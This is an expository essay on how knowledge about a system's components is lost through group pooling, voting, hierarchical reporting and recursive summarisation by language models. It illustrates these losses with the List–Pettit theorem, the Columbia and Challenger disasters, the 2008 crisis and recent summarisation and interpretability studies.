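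There is less evidence about people who pool their understanding of an AI system. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people 36 short explanations of an algorithm that scores job-seekers in Austria. Most worked in groups of three to five, and 12 worked alone. Discussion helped the groups reach a shared understanding and find arguments for and against using the algorithm, but the people who worked alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks. The study was small, and everyone had the same explanations, so the groups had little to pool except their opinions and experience.

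### Sharing verdicts instead of facts

Experts often share their conclusions but not the underlying facts, either to save time or to protect secrets. Chu and Shen show when this loses information. One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance of a match, whichever type it sees. Combining these reports doesn't reveal whether the connectors match, although combining the two connector types would. In 60 test cases that involved connector type, capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while sharing the specifications gave it all 60 times.

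Probabilities are enough when each expert has separate evidence about the same thing. Suppose two sensors are each right 70 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and a fault has a 50 percent chance beforehand. If both indicate a fault, the odds of a fault are $(0.7/0.3)^2 \approx 5.4$ to one, or about 84 percent, which anyone can calculate from the two 70 percent reports. The connector case is different because the answer depends on a combination of facts, as it did with the two random bits, so verdicts lose the most information about interactions.

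Voting discards even more information and can lead a group to contradict itself. This can happen, for example, when three reviewers vote on whether component A is safe, whether component B is safe, and whether both are.

| Reviewer | A is safe | B is safe | Both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgments are consistent, but majorities judge that A is safe, that B is safe, and that they are not both safe. This is the voting paradox behind Boyd's example of three people who disagree about the causes of an event.

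Another voting rule would not solve it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that when a group has to judge two claims, the claim that both are true, and the denials of all three, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of judgments, provided that each member's are complete and consistent.
- It gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.
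- It counts all members equally.
- It decides each claim only from the members' judgments on that claim, using the same rule for every claim.

The table is enough to prove this for three reviewers. The last two conditions imply that the group's decision on a claim depends only on how many reviewers accept it, and that the same number of votes has the same result for every claim. When two reviewers accept a claim, one accepts its denial, and the group must accept exactly one of the pair. So either two votes are enough and one is not, or one is enough and two are not. Both cases lead to a contradiction. If two are enough and one is not, the group accepts that A is safe and that B is safe but denies that both are. If one is enough and two are not, the group denies that A is safe and that B is safe but accepts that both are.

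### Ways round the paradox

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can vote only on A and B separately, then derive from those votes whether both are safe. It then concludes that they are, although two of the three reviewers each think one component is unsafe. Or it can vote only on whether both are safe. It then rejects the pair but has no agreed view on which component is at fault, so it can't tell the firm which one to repair.

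The choice between these two procedures also affects how often the group makes a mistake. Suppose each reviewer judges each component correctly 80 percent of the time and all errors are independent.

| Truth | Group votes on A and B | Group votes only on "both are safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | Approves 80% of the time | Approves 70% of the time |
| Only one is safe | Approves 9% of the time | Approves 7% of the time |

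Voting on the components approves more safe pairs than voting only on the pair as a whole, but also slightly more unsafe ones. An employer that worries mainly about unsafe products might therefore prefer to vote only on the pair.

Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for any verdict also prevents contradictions. If the group accepted that A is safe, that B is safe, and that A and B are not both safe, fewer than a third of the reviewers would have rejected each claim. At least one reviewer would then have accepted all three, which no consistent reviewer does. However, the group often reaches no verdict under this rule. With three reviewers, all of them must agree.

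Majority voting is safe if the reviewers differ only in strictness, so that a stricter reviewer rejects everything a more lenient one rejects. The majority then always agrees with the middle reviewer, whose judgments are consistent. Reviewers 2 and 3 do not fit this pattern, because each accepts a component that the other rejects. Specialists in different components may often disagree in this way, since each sees problems that the others miss.

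The remaining option is to let the specialist in each component judge it, rather than counting everyone's opinion equally. An employer does roughly this when it accepts each supplier's word about its own product. This avoids the contradiction, but A and B can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, and no specialist has the job of judging the combination.

The reviewers could explain their votes before using any of these rules. If reviewer 2 demonstrates a real defect in B, the other two will probably change their minds, and the contradiction will disappear. List and Pettit's theorem applies to groups that combine judgments without sharing their reasons.

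### Vocabulary and secrecy

Engineers from different firms have an advantage over the agents in HiddenBench, which were not told that their information differed. The text-recognition engineer knows that the extractor's engineer knows other things, but this awareness helps only partly. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ, the share of correct answers on three tasks rose from about 23 to 37 percent. Telling them to share everything raised it to 47 percent, still well short of the 73 percent they reached when they had all the facts.

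The agents also had an advantage over the engineers, because they wrote in the same language and gave words the same meaning. The text-recognition engineer may use "correct text" to mean that every character is right, while the extractor's engineer may use it to mean that the words are also in reading order. The two could agree that the service produces correct text. Unlike the people in the logicians' example, they have the words to describe the difference, but neither has noticed it.

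Firms may also not be free to share what they know. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024) develops a logic for reasoning about which knowledge group members are allowed to combine. In one example, a customer is allowed to learn the rules that describe how users behave, but not necessarily the data about those users. Competing firms can therefore seldom use forced disclosure, the remedy that worked best on HiddenBench.

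A narrow question may be enough, as it was for the agent with the error code. The text-recognition firm could say whether its service keeps columns apart, and it wouldn't have to reveal how the service works. But the extractor's engineer has to suspect that columns matter before asking.

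## How explanations change on the way up an organisation

The engineers who could pool what they know rarely make the final decision about a product. A director or a regulator does, usually from a report that summarises other reports. An important fact may never come up in a meeting, as in the hidden-profile experiments, but even if an engineer writes it down clearly, a manager two levels up may cut it to shorten the report.

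### Why reports get shorter

Suppose 512 teams each write a ten-page report and every manager has eight people reporting to them. Each of the 64 managers above the teams reads 80 pages. If they passed everything on, the eight managers above them would have 640 pages each, and the director would have 5,120. To avoid this, each manager writes ten pages about the 80 they have read. The director then reads only 80 pages, so about 98 percent of the original text is lost even if nobody is careless.

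A ten-page summary cannot include all the evidence in an 80-page report, so managers mostly pass on conclusions. March and Simon (1993) call this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. Someone draws inferences from evidence and communicates the inferences instead of the evidence. Readers at the next level cannot check the reasoning, so they have to judge the conclusions by how much they trust the sender.

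For example, the team behind the hiring tool's extractor might find that 1 percent of fields were wrong on 2,000 typed résumés, and add that only 40 of these contained tables. People at the next level may read only that the extractor is accurate. It is still just as unreliable on tables, but nobody higher up has a reason to ask about them. If readers cannot check a conclusion against the component's behaviour, it no longer explains that behaviour.

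### Williamson's model

The economist Oliver Williamson gave the loss a formula. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction $a$ of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If $a$ is the same at every step and the organisation has $n$ levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

$$A = a^{\,n-1}.$$

Seven levels have six handovers, so if each preserves 90 percent, $0.9^6 \approx 53$ percent is left. Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit, so his $a$ measures obedience to instructions rather than the accuracy of reports, but he applied the same reasoning to information travelling upwards.

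*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and arguments one after another, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. The participants often believed they had left out nothing essential. When eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, the last drawing was of a cat.

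Other economists, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, argued that effective monitoring could keep such errors in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. That is true for a manager who has only the copy, but one who phones the engineer to ask about tables is going back to the original. The formula therefore best describes an organisation in which nobody does this.

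### What gets left out

The figure of 53 percent also doesn't show whether some statements are more likely to disappear than others. Suppose a report contains 18 reassuring statements and two warnings, and each handover drops a random tenth of them. After six handovers, there is about a 78 percent chance that at least one warning is left. Now suppose that managers keep 92 percent of the reassuring statements and 72 percent of the warnings at each handover. The first handover still preserves 90 percent of the report on average, and 56 percent of it reaches the top, slightly more than before. But the chance that at least one warning arrives falls to 26 percent.

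What survives also depends on the kind of information. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways managers supervise staff. Output control, which judges people by measured results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control, which concerns how people do their work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions. The study was about supervision, not technical reports, but an explanation of a component resembles behaviour control because it describes how the component works and under what conditions.

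A finding about an AI model can lose its conditions in this way even if its main number stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested a hand-built circuit that reproduced nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its wrong ones. In a company, a researcher with only one line to describe this result could truthfully write that the circuit agreed with the model on almost 99 percent of the test prompts. A department head might then report an explanation that covers 99 percent of the model's behaviour on one task, and the board might read that the company can explain 99 percent of what its model does. The researcher's line leaves out the difference between right and wrong answers, and the board's version also leaves out the restriction to one task.

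Interactions are especially easy to lose because each half of one looks unimportant by itself. The two-column fault in the hiring tool depends on the order in which one firm's service reads a page and on how another firm's extractor assigns dates. A manager at the first firm has little reason to mention reading order in a summary, since every character is correct. If each detail has to pass three managers in its own firm, and each manager independently has an even chance of keeping it, the probability that both details reach the top is $0.5^6$, or less than 2 percent.

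### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds into the space shuttle Columbia's flight in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces e-mails, slides and a meeting transcript from the following two weeks, so readers can follow a finding up the organisation almost sentence by sentence.

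A Debris Assessment Team of engineers from NASA, Boeing and another contractor estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply an object will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The foam in Crater's test data measured about 3 cubic inches. The team believed this piece measured 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much, although later analysis reduced the ratio to 400.

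On the morning of 24 January, the team spent 40 minutes briefing the Mission Evaluation Room, an engineering group. Its manager then took about three minutes to summarise the briefing for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight.

| Step | Foam far larger than in Crater's tests | One case still to analyse | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 | Stated | Stated | The analysis shows no threat to safe flight |
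| Manager's summary, 8:00 | Missing | Stated | No threat seen "yet" |
| Chair's restatement in the same meeting | Missing | Missing | Nothing to do differently on this flight, perhaps repairs later |
| Log entry, 8:59 | Missing | Missing | There appears to be no threat, but repairs are likely |
| Official minutes | Missing | Missing | No mention of the foam |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board writes that the uncertainties dropped out when the manager condensed the briefing. But according to the transcript, he told the meeting that there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. The chair left these doubts out when she put his conclusion into her own words. He agreed with her version, and nobody asked a technical question.

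One of the engineers' slides became famous. According to its title, the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that Crater tended to overestimate damage. The difference in size appeared in the last line. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" with widely different meanings. But the engineers also stressed the limits of their analysis aloud, so poor slides can explain only part of what happened. Tufte had earlier criticised the engineers in the Challenger disaster, and *Representation and Misrepresentation* accuses him of finding fault with them without being sure of the facts.

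A complete report would not have settled the matter either. The analysis dealt mainly with the tiles and much less with the panels along the front edge of the wing, where the foam had struck. On 27 January a manager asked several engineers whether they agreed that there was no threat to safety, and all of them did. Most of the structural engineers still wanted satellite images of the wing, which could have shown whether their estimate was right, but Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that NASA's managers had already turned down a request for them. The team did not mention in its briefing that the engineers wanted the images.

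On 29 January a senior NASA official accepted an offer of images from the Defense Department, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had concluded that there was no safety issue. Nobody took the images. An uncertain estimate had become a conclusion, and that conclusion was a reason not to collect the evidence that could have tested it. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

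The documents also show that the losses were selective. During the flight, an engineer at another NASA centre ran simulations of landing with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of colleagues and the most unfavourable ones only to his managers and a few engineers. NASA's problem database had a similar bias. It recorded a foam strike on the heat shield only if managers had classed it as an anomaly, so anyone who consulted the database would have underestimated how often foam hit the shuttle.

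### Challenger and structural secrecy

NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, in 1986, after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) found that knowledge of the danger was dispersed among separate parts of the organisation. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation is divided up makes it harder for information to pass between groups and reach the top, even if nobody means to hide anything. According to Psych Safety's summary of her work, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, raised their concerns, but the relevant information never came together in one place.

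NASA condensed some of the evidence into labels. It had put the joint in the highest category of its list of critical parts, later moved it to a lower one, assuming that a second O-ring provided a backup, and marked the problem as closed in its reporting system the month before the launch. Each review could rely on the label without re-examining the evidence. On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. The Thiokol engineers recommended a delay. Thiokol then held a private discussion in which only managers voted, and the company reversed its advice. A NASA official asked whether anybody had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

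The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern 17 years later. Reviewers judged foam strikes one at a time and took each safe return as evidence that the next strike would be harmless. All the responsible parties signed every readiness review, which in the Board's view meant that no one was accountable.

### A letter to the Queen

At NASA, people lower down had doubts that never reached the top. The banking system before 2008 had a different weakness, which was that nobody was in charge at the level where its parts met. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had seen the credit crunch coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question, and Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarised the discussion in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*.

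One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, they wrote, but most risk calculations covered only "slices of financial activity". People seemed to be doing their own jobs properly, and often well by the usual measures, but together their work produced connected imbalances over which no single authority had jurisdiction. The risk to the whole system was vast, even though each individual risk may rightly have looked small.

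Accurate reports can add up to a false picture. In a simplified case, bank A insures its loans with bank B, B insures its own with C, and C insures its own with A. Each reports that it is covered, which is true provided that its insurer can pay. A director who added up the three reports would find no uncovered risk, but if many borrowers default at once, all three banks fail together. Each bank assumes that another will keep its promise, just as the two firms relied on each other for correct job titles and a correct list.

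Besley and Hennessy also mention other causes, including herd behaviour, wishful thinking and the profits that bankers, households and the government were making. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements had issued warnings, so some information about the whole system reached the top but had little effect. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson and several colleagues thought the letter inadequate and wrote a rival one, reproduced in Hodgson's *Letter to the Queen*.

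An organisation can also respond to bad news by changing the model that produced it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares past disasters with current AI practice, describes a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed how exposed its bonds were to rising interest rates. The bank's risk department then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

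### Keeping a link to the evidence

The simplest remedy is to cite the tests behind each conclusion, so that readers higher up the organisation can look them up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for using slides instead of technical papers. Kroll and colleagues recommend traceability, which links records of a system's design to reviews at particular stages and handovers.

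No director can follow every link, since that would mean reading the 5,120 pages again, but checking a sample may be enough to find a problem. Suppose a report makes 80 claims, four of which rest on weak evidence. A director who traces ten randomly chosen claims back to the original tests has about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. This helps only if the director or an adviser can recognise weak evidence. The NASA engineers who relied on Boeing's analysis lacked the training to evaluate Crater. The Boeing engineers who ran it were working for the first time without guidance from the office that knew it best.

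Documents also take time to produce, and Kroll and colleagues warn that producing them can become a ritual, with nobody using the results. A large amount of irrelevant paperwork may be worse than none, because it can hide the risks it is supposed to record. Kroll and colleagues also think the claim that documentation reduces risk in AI companies still needs testing.

### Channels past a level

Staff could also report directly to people several levels up. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated related arrangements, including a second hierarchy alongside the first, in organisations with three to eleven levels. A second route might help. If a fact has a 53 percent chance of reaching the top by one route, as in Williamson's figures, adding another route with the same chance raises this to 78 percent, provided that the two routes lose facts independently. For each of the warnings that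 managers tended to cut, the chance would rise only from 14 to 26 percent.

NASA had something like a second route, since safety staff attended the meetings about the foam. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board they simply listened and concurred, so this route added nothing. Staff at the Kennedy Space Center also tried to bypass the hierarchy by asking the Defense Department for images, but programme managers cancelled the request because it was unofficial and apologised for the breach of "proper channels".

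A direct channel therefore needs official standing and protection for those who use it, and senior people have to spend time on messages that will often be false alarms. Even then, being allowed to object may change little. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. Their example is internet companies that set an "error budget", a limit on failures after which engineers can hold back new features. Leaders can usually override the limit, but then have to explain why. Error budgets work partly because reliability is also good for business, and addressing a safety concern may not always be.

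### People responsible for the joins

Foam from the fuel tank damaged the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle, so the accident resulted from an interaction between two components with separate managers. NASA had an office for integrating the shuttle's systems, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it handled every system except the orbiter. The orbiter's office usually sent no one to the integration board's meetings. Responsibility for the falling foam moved between the orbiter's office and the tank's, and no office followed the problem continuously. The investigators recommended an integration office that covered every part, including the orbiter.

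For the hiring tool, the employer could make one person responsible for everything that passes between the text-recognition service and the extractor. That person would test the two together on jumbled pages and, unlike either supplier, would have a reason to report on reading order. The job requires someone who understands and has access to both components, and such people are scarce. If that person reports to a manager who also has a deadline to meet, they will be under the same pressure as everyone else to condense their findings.

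### Evaluators with a view of several parts

Evaluators from outside the chain can avoid some of that pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a technical authority within NASA that would analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for the programme's schedule or cost. In banking, regulators were already separate from the firms they watched, but none was responsible for the whole system. Besley and Hennessy suggested that the Treasury, the Bank of England and other bodies develop a shared capacity to look out for new dangers. The British Academy's *Financial and economic horizon-scanning* describes a second forum, in December 2009, on whether British institutions could develop that capacity.

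Independent reviewers do not always have influence. An advisory panel told NASA in 1985 to stop treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle, and a separate review repeated the warning in 1999. Changes NASA made after Challenger also weakened as managers cut costs and moved work to contractors.

An outside evaluator of an AI product would need to examine components from several firms at once, and each firm may refuse access to protect its secrets. An evaluator who could read all four firms' documents but not run their components together would still depend on what each firm chose to write down.

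## Language models that summarise many component explanations

An evaluator who receives documents about hundreds of components could have a language model read them in batches, summarise each batch and then summarise the summaries. Computer scientists call this recursive or hierarchical summarisation, and it usually has four steps:

1. The model describes each component, using its code, its documentation or measurements of its behaviour.
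2. The model, or a person, sorts the descriptions into groups short enough to read at once.
3. The model summarises each group.
4. The summaries take the place of the descriptions, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until a single overview is left.

Summarising the explanations with a language model produces the same hierarchy as the managers above the 512 teams, and each summary leaves out about as much. The model can rewrite every summary whenever a supplier releases a new version, which no group of managers would do. But a single model probably omits the same kinds of detail in every group, whereas managers differ in what they leave out.

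### Describing the parts of a neural network

Researchers have applied the procedure to the inside of a network. Tracing a model's answer produces a graph of the features or neurons that contributed to it, and people have usually worked out by hand what each one does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated that work in *ADAG* and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier studies of such graphs had found that models first recall the state and then its capital.

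For each neuron in the graph, ADAG measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activity and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next word. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects. If two neurons respond to "Dallas", but one raises the score of "Austin" by 5 and the other lowers it by 5, their average effect is zero, so a description of the pair would suggest that they do nothing. When ADAG formed 16 groups, only 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output measured, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering method.

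A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. Another model sees only a description and the text, and predicts which words the group responds to or which outputs it favours. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the measurements, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers scored descriptions written by people in the same way:

| Group of neurons | Inputs, human description | Inputs, automatic | Outputs, human description | Outputs, automatic |
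|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| "Texas" | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| "Say Austin" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic descriptions did as well as the human ones on inputs and better on outputs, though choosing the best of several candidates may have given ADAG an advantage. Each score covers only one group, so the scores don't show whether someone who read all eight descriptions would understand why the model answers "Austin". ADAG's graphs, like Anthropic's, take the attention patterns as given, and a summary of a graph can't explain what the graph leaves out, such as the causes of error nodes.

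*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent receives a circuit and examples of its inputs and outputs. The agent must assign each component one of five roles, such as "mapper" or "combiner", describe what the component does, and then describe the task that the whole circuit performs. But the 84 circuits have fewer than two components on average, and the largest has ten, so there is often little to combine. An agent might also work out the task from the examples without understanding the components.

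How components are grouped affects which interactions a summary can describe. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent studies each component of a circuit separately, and a model then groups those with the same function. Grouping by function shortens the list, but it can separate components that work together. In the hiring tool, the text-recognition service and the extractor do different jobs, so they would be summarised separately, and only the top-level summary would cover both.

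### Describing a software system

*CodeWiki* (2025) applies the procedure to large collections of code. It documents the smallest modules first and works upwards. For each larger module, the model receives the documentation of the modules inside it, a tree of all the modules and a list of which parts depend on which. The model is instructed to explain how features interact. Because the list of dependencies is supplied separately from the summaries, a connection between two modules can reach the top even if neither module's summary mentions it.

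Tests of such documentation vary in how much they reveal. *CodeWiki* writes criteria for each codebase and has AI agents judge the documentation against them. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) measures completeness by the proportion of required sections that are present and the proportion of important names from the code that appear in the text. An overview of the hiring tool could score full marks on both by naming all four components under the right headings, even if it never mentioned the order in which the text-recognition service reads a page.

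*RepoSummary* (2025) also tests whether the links between documentation and code are correct, and whether the documentation helps developers with realistic tasks, which is closer to a test of understanding. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) argues that most systems for documenting whole code repositories leave their criteria for good documentation implicit in the prompts. It takes explicit criteria from engineering standards instead.

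### Why a later summary cannot restore a detail

Let $Y$ be an outcome that somebody wants to predict, such as the hiring tool's recommendation for a particular CV. Let $T$ be the full text about the components and $S$ a summary that a model writes from $T$ alone. A theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(Y;S) \le I(Y;T),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the measure used earlier for the two random bits. No summary can contain more information about the outcome than the text behind it, and a summary of the summary can contain no more than $S$.

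The theorem does not force a summary to lose anything useful. A summary may drop half the text and still support exactly the same predictions. The difficulty is knowing which half to drop when the importance of a detail depends on another component. In the system that outputs 1 when two random bits differ, suppose that report $T_1$ gives the first bit and $T_2$ gives the second. Neither bit alone says anything about the output, so a summariser that sees one report and keeps only what helps to predict the output will drop the bit. If both summaries do this, then

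$$I(Y;T_1,T_2) = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad I(Y;S_1,S_2) = 0.$$

A model cannot recover the answer from $S_1$ and $S_2$, however it processes them. Likewise, it cannot find the two-column fault if the summaries of the text-recognition service and the extractor each omit their half of it.

Lack of space is rarely the real obstacle. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) note in *MaxIM* that a summary's length limits the information it can hold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens could in theory encode about 8,300 yes-or-no facts. Readable prose holds far fewer, but it would still have room for a sentence about reading order if the summariser had a reason to include one.

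### Recursive summaries compared with reading everything at once

A model that reads all the original descriptions together avoids the intermediate summaries, but it may use some parts of the text better than others. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches). In one set-up, the model read the whole debate at once. In the other, recursive set-up, it summarised each speech under fixed headings, then separately summarised all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and finally combined these four summaries.

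To find out how much of each speech survived, another model tried to reconstruct it from the final summary alone. The researchers compared the reconstruction with the original and fitted a curve relating the score to the speaker's place in the debate. Their coefficients imply the following scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
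| GPT-5 | All at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | Recursive | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | All at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Recursive | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | All at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Recursive | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Recursion spread the model's attention more evenly, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then represented the first speakers less well. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias. An overview could therefore omit a component simply because its description came in the middle of a long file.

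Recursion did not remove every bias. Speakers of less common languages still fared worse, and some models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties. Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier work found recursion helpful for scientific papers, which have standard sections, but harmful for other kinds of text. They attribute their success to dividing speeches by the elements of a political argument rather than at arbitrary points. For an AI product, it may be natural to divide the text by component, but a fault like the two-column one involves more than one component.

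Medical reviews combine the findings of many separate studies, which is closer to the task of combining explanations. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) generated summaries on 30 topics, each covering 15 to 50 studies. They tested recursion only with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. One group of experts compared pairs of summaries, and other experts rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary covered the studies' main claims and how accurately it reported them.

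| Method with Mistral-7B | Average words | Preferred overall | Judged clearer | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies at once | 515 | 36% | 30% | 3.86 | 3.18 |
| All at once, sorted into categories by experts | 301 | 37% | 37% | 3.81 | 3.27 |
| Recursive, with the same categories | 252 | 58% | 62% | 3.51 | 2.70 |

The experts who compared summaries liked the recursive ones best, but other experts rated these lowest for coverage and accuracy. The differences in ratings are small enough to be due to chance, and the recursive summaries were only half as long as the plain ones. The accuracy rating is also imperfect, since experts gave the reviews' own abstracts only 2.30. But Hsu and colleagues found more generally that preference and clarity did not go together with coverage or accuracy. A firm that chose a summarising method by asking readers which they liked could therefore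 end up with a less accurate one.

### Lost details and added claims

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, measured which kinds of information models leave out. They gave six models from 2024 the full text of each of 16 novels, which averaged about 100,000 tokens, and asked questions about particular passages. The models answered each question with a short summary. On questions about events, the answers contained 87 percent of the passages' main themes, 52 percent of the supporting points and 25 percent of the details. On questions about meaning, the shares were 85, 50 and 17 percent.

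These losses occurred in one step, with a question directing the model to the right passage. A recursive pipeline would repeat the step at each level, usually without such a question.

The answers also contained unsupported statements, of which 95 percent added something absent from the source and 5 percent misreported something in it. However, the evaluators compared each answer only with the passage of about 4,000 tokens that the question was based on, while the models had read the entire book. A true statement from another chapter could therefore have counted as an addition, so the 95 percent figure probably overstates how much the models invented.

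A summary can also go wrong by dropping a qualification. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) on how language models tend to overgeneralise when they summarise scientific studies. Similarly, a manager left out the limits of the extractor's test results by reporting only that it was accurate.

### Links to the source

The simplest repair is to attach the original text to every claim in a summary. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a reading tool that does this for scientific papers. A language model summarises each paragraph in two to five points and must copy the sentence that supports each one. It then summarises the sections from those points. Readers can open any section and hover over a point to see the evidence for it. For a section's points, that evidence is the summaries beneath it, so a reader may have to go down several levels to reach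 the original text.

Five computer science researchers used the tool and an ordinary PDF reader on two papers. On average, they reported that the tool made it easier to understand a paper and find information, although some had trouble finding specific details. They did not rate their own performance higher with it. Five people's opinions are weak evidence, and the tool's novelty may have influenced them.

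A reader who follows the links can catch invented claims and missing qualifications, but not facts that the summary left out, because those have no links. An auditor could check every statement in the hiring tool's overview, find them all correct, and still not learn about the reading order.

### Passes that look for one thing

A model could catch omissions of that kind by making a separate pass that looks only for interactions. For each connection in the system's graph, it would read the two components' full documents, not the summaries, and list anything that one component assumes and the other does not guarantee. For a product with 40 components and 60 connections, this takes 60 comparisons, compared with 780 to check every pair. This pass would miss interactions between components that nobody knows are connected, and those that depend on three components at once.

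The closest evidence comes from the parliamentary debates. Summarising the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately reduced every model's bias against middle speakers. Combining the speech summaries directly helped much less, and it increased the bias in the two smallest models. A model may therefore overlook less when each pass has one narrow task, but the experiment measured how well the summaries represented speakers and did not involve interactions between them.

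### Questions sent back to the components

The data-processing inequality applies only while the summariser has no other source of information. A model that can send questions to a component's owner, or run the component, can get information that the first summary left out. For example, when it combines the summaries of the text-recognition service and the extractor, it could check whether the service outputs words in the order the extractor expects.

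The experiment with the table of error codes supports this, because the group did better once the agent with the table knew which code mattered. In the network pipeline, the researchers could test descriptions against the system itself by changing the components' activity, something that comparing documents cannot do. Arora and colleagues report that ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice from Llama, and that adjusting those groups changed the model's behaviour.

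The language model still has to send the right questions. Using the same standard questions for every component, about order, units, missing values and unusual layouts, would make this depend less on luck. But each supplier would have to answer them, and a supplier that had never tested a two-column page might answer wrongly.

### Training a model to summarise repeatedly

Jeong and colleagues trained a model to lose less information when it repeatedly rewrites its own summary. The model reads a scientific paper in 500-token pieces. After each piece, it updates a summary of at most 500 tokens and cannot see that piece again. Another model later answers multiple-choice questions from the final summary, and may decline to answer. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a third of a point.

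During training, a separate model called a critic supplies two extra rewards after each update. One measures how much easier the right answers become to predict when the critic can see the summary. The other discourages invention. If $z$ is the new summary, with tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and $h$ is the previous summary together with the new piece of text, this reward is

$$\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_i \big[\log q(z_i \mid z_{<i}, h) - \log q(z_i \mid z_{<i})\big],$$

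where $q$ is the probability that the critic assigns and $z_{<i}$ is the part of the summary before token $i$. Suppose the critic gives a word a probability of 0.2 when it sees the text and 0.01 when it does not. The word adds $\ln 20 \approx 3$ to the sum. An invented word is no more probable with the text than without it, so it adds nothing or counts against the summary.

| Method | Score on the questions | Score on details found only in early pieces |
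|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, no training | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| Trained only on the final score | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| Trained with both extra rewards | 66.4% | 48.6% |

Without the reward that discouraged invention, the score fell to 51.5 percent. The untrained model declined 68.1 percent of the questions, and the scoring rule implies that it answered fewer than 1 percent incorrectly. Allowing it 2,000 tokens instead of 500 raised its score to 64.3 percent, so lengthening the summary helped nearly as much as training did.

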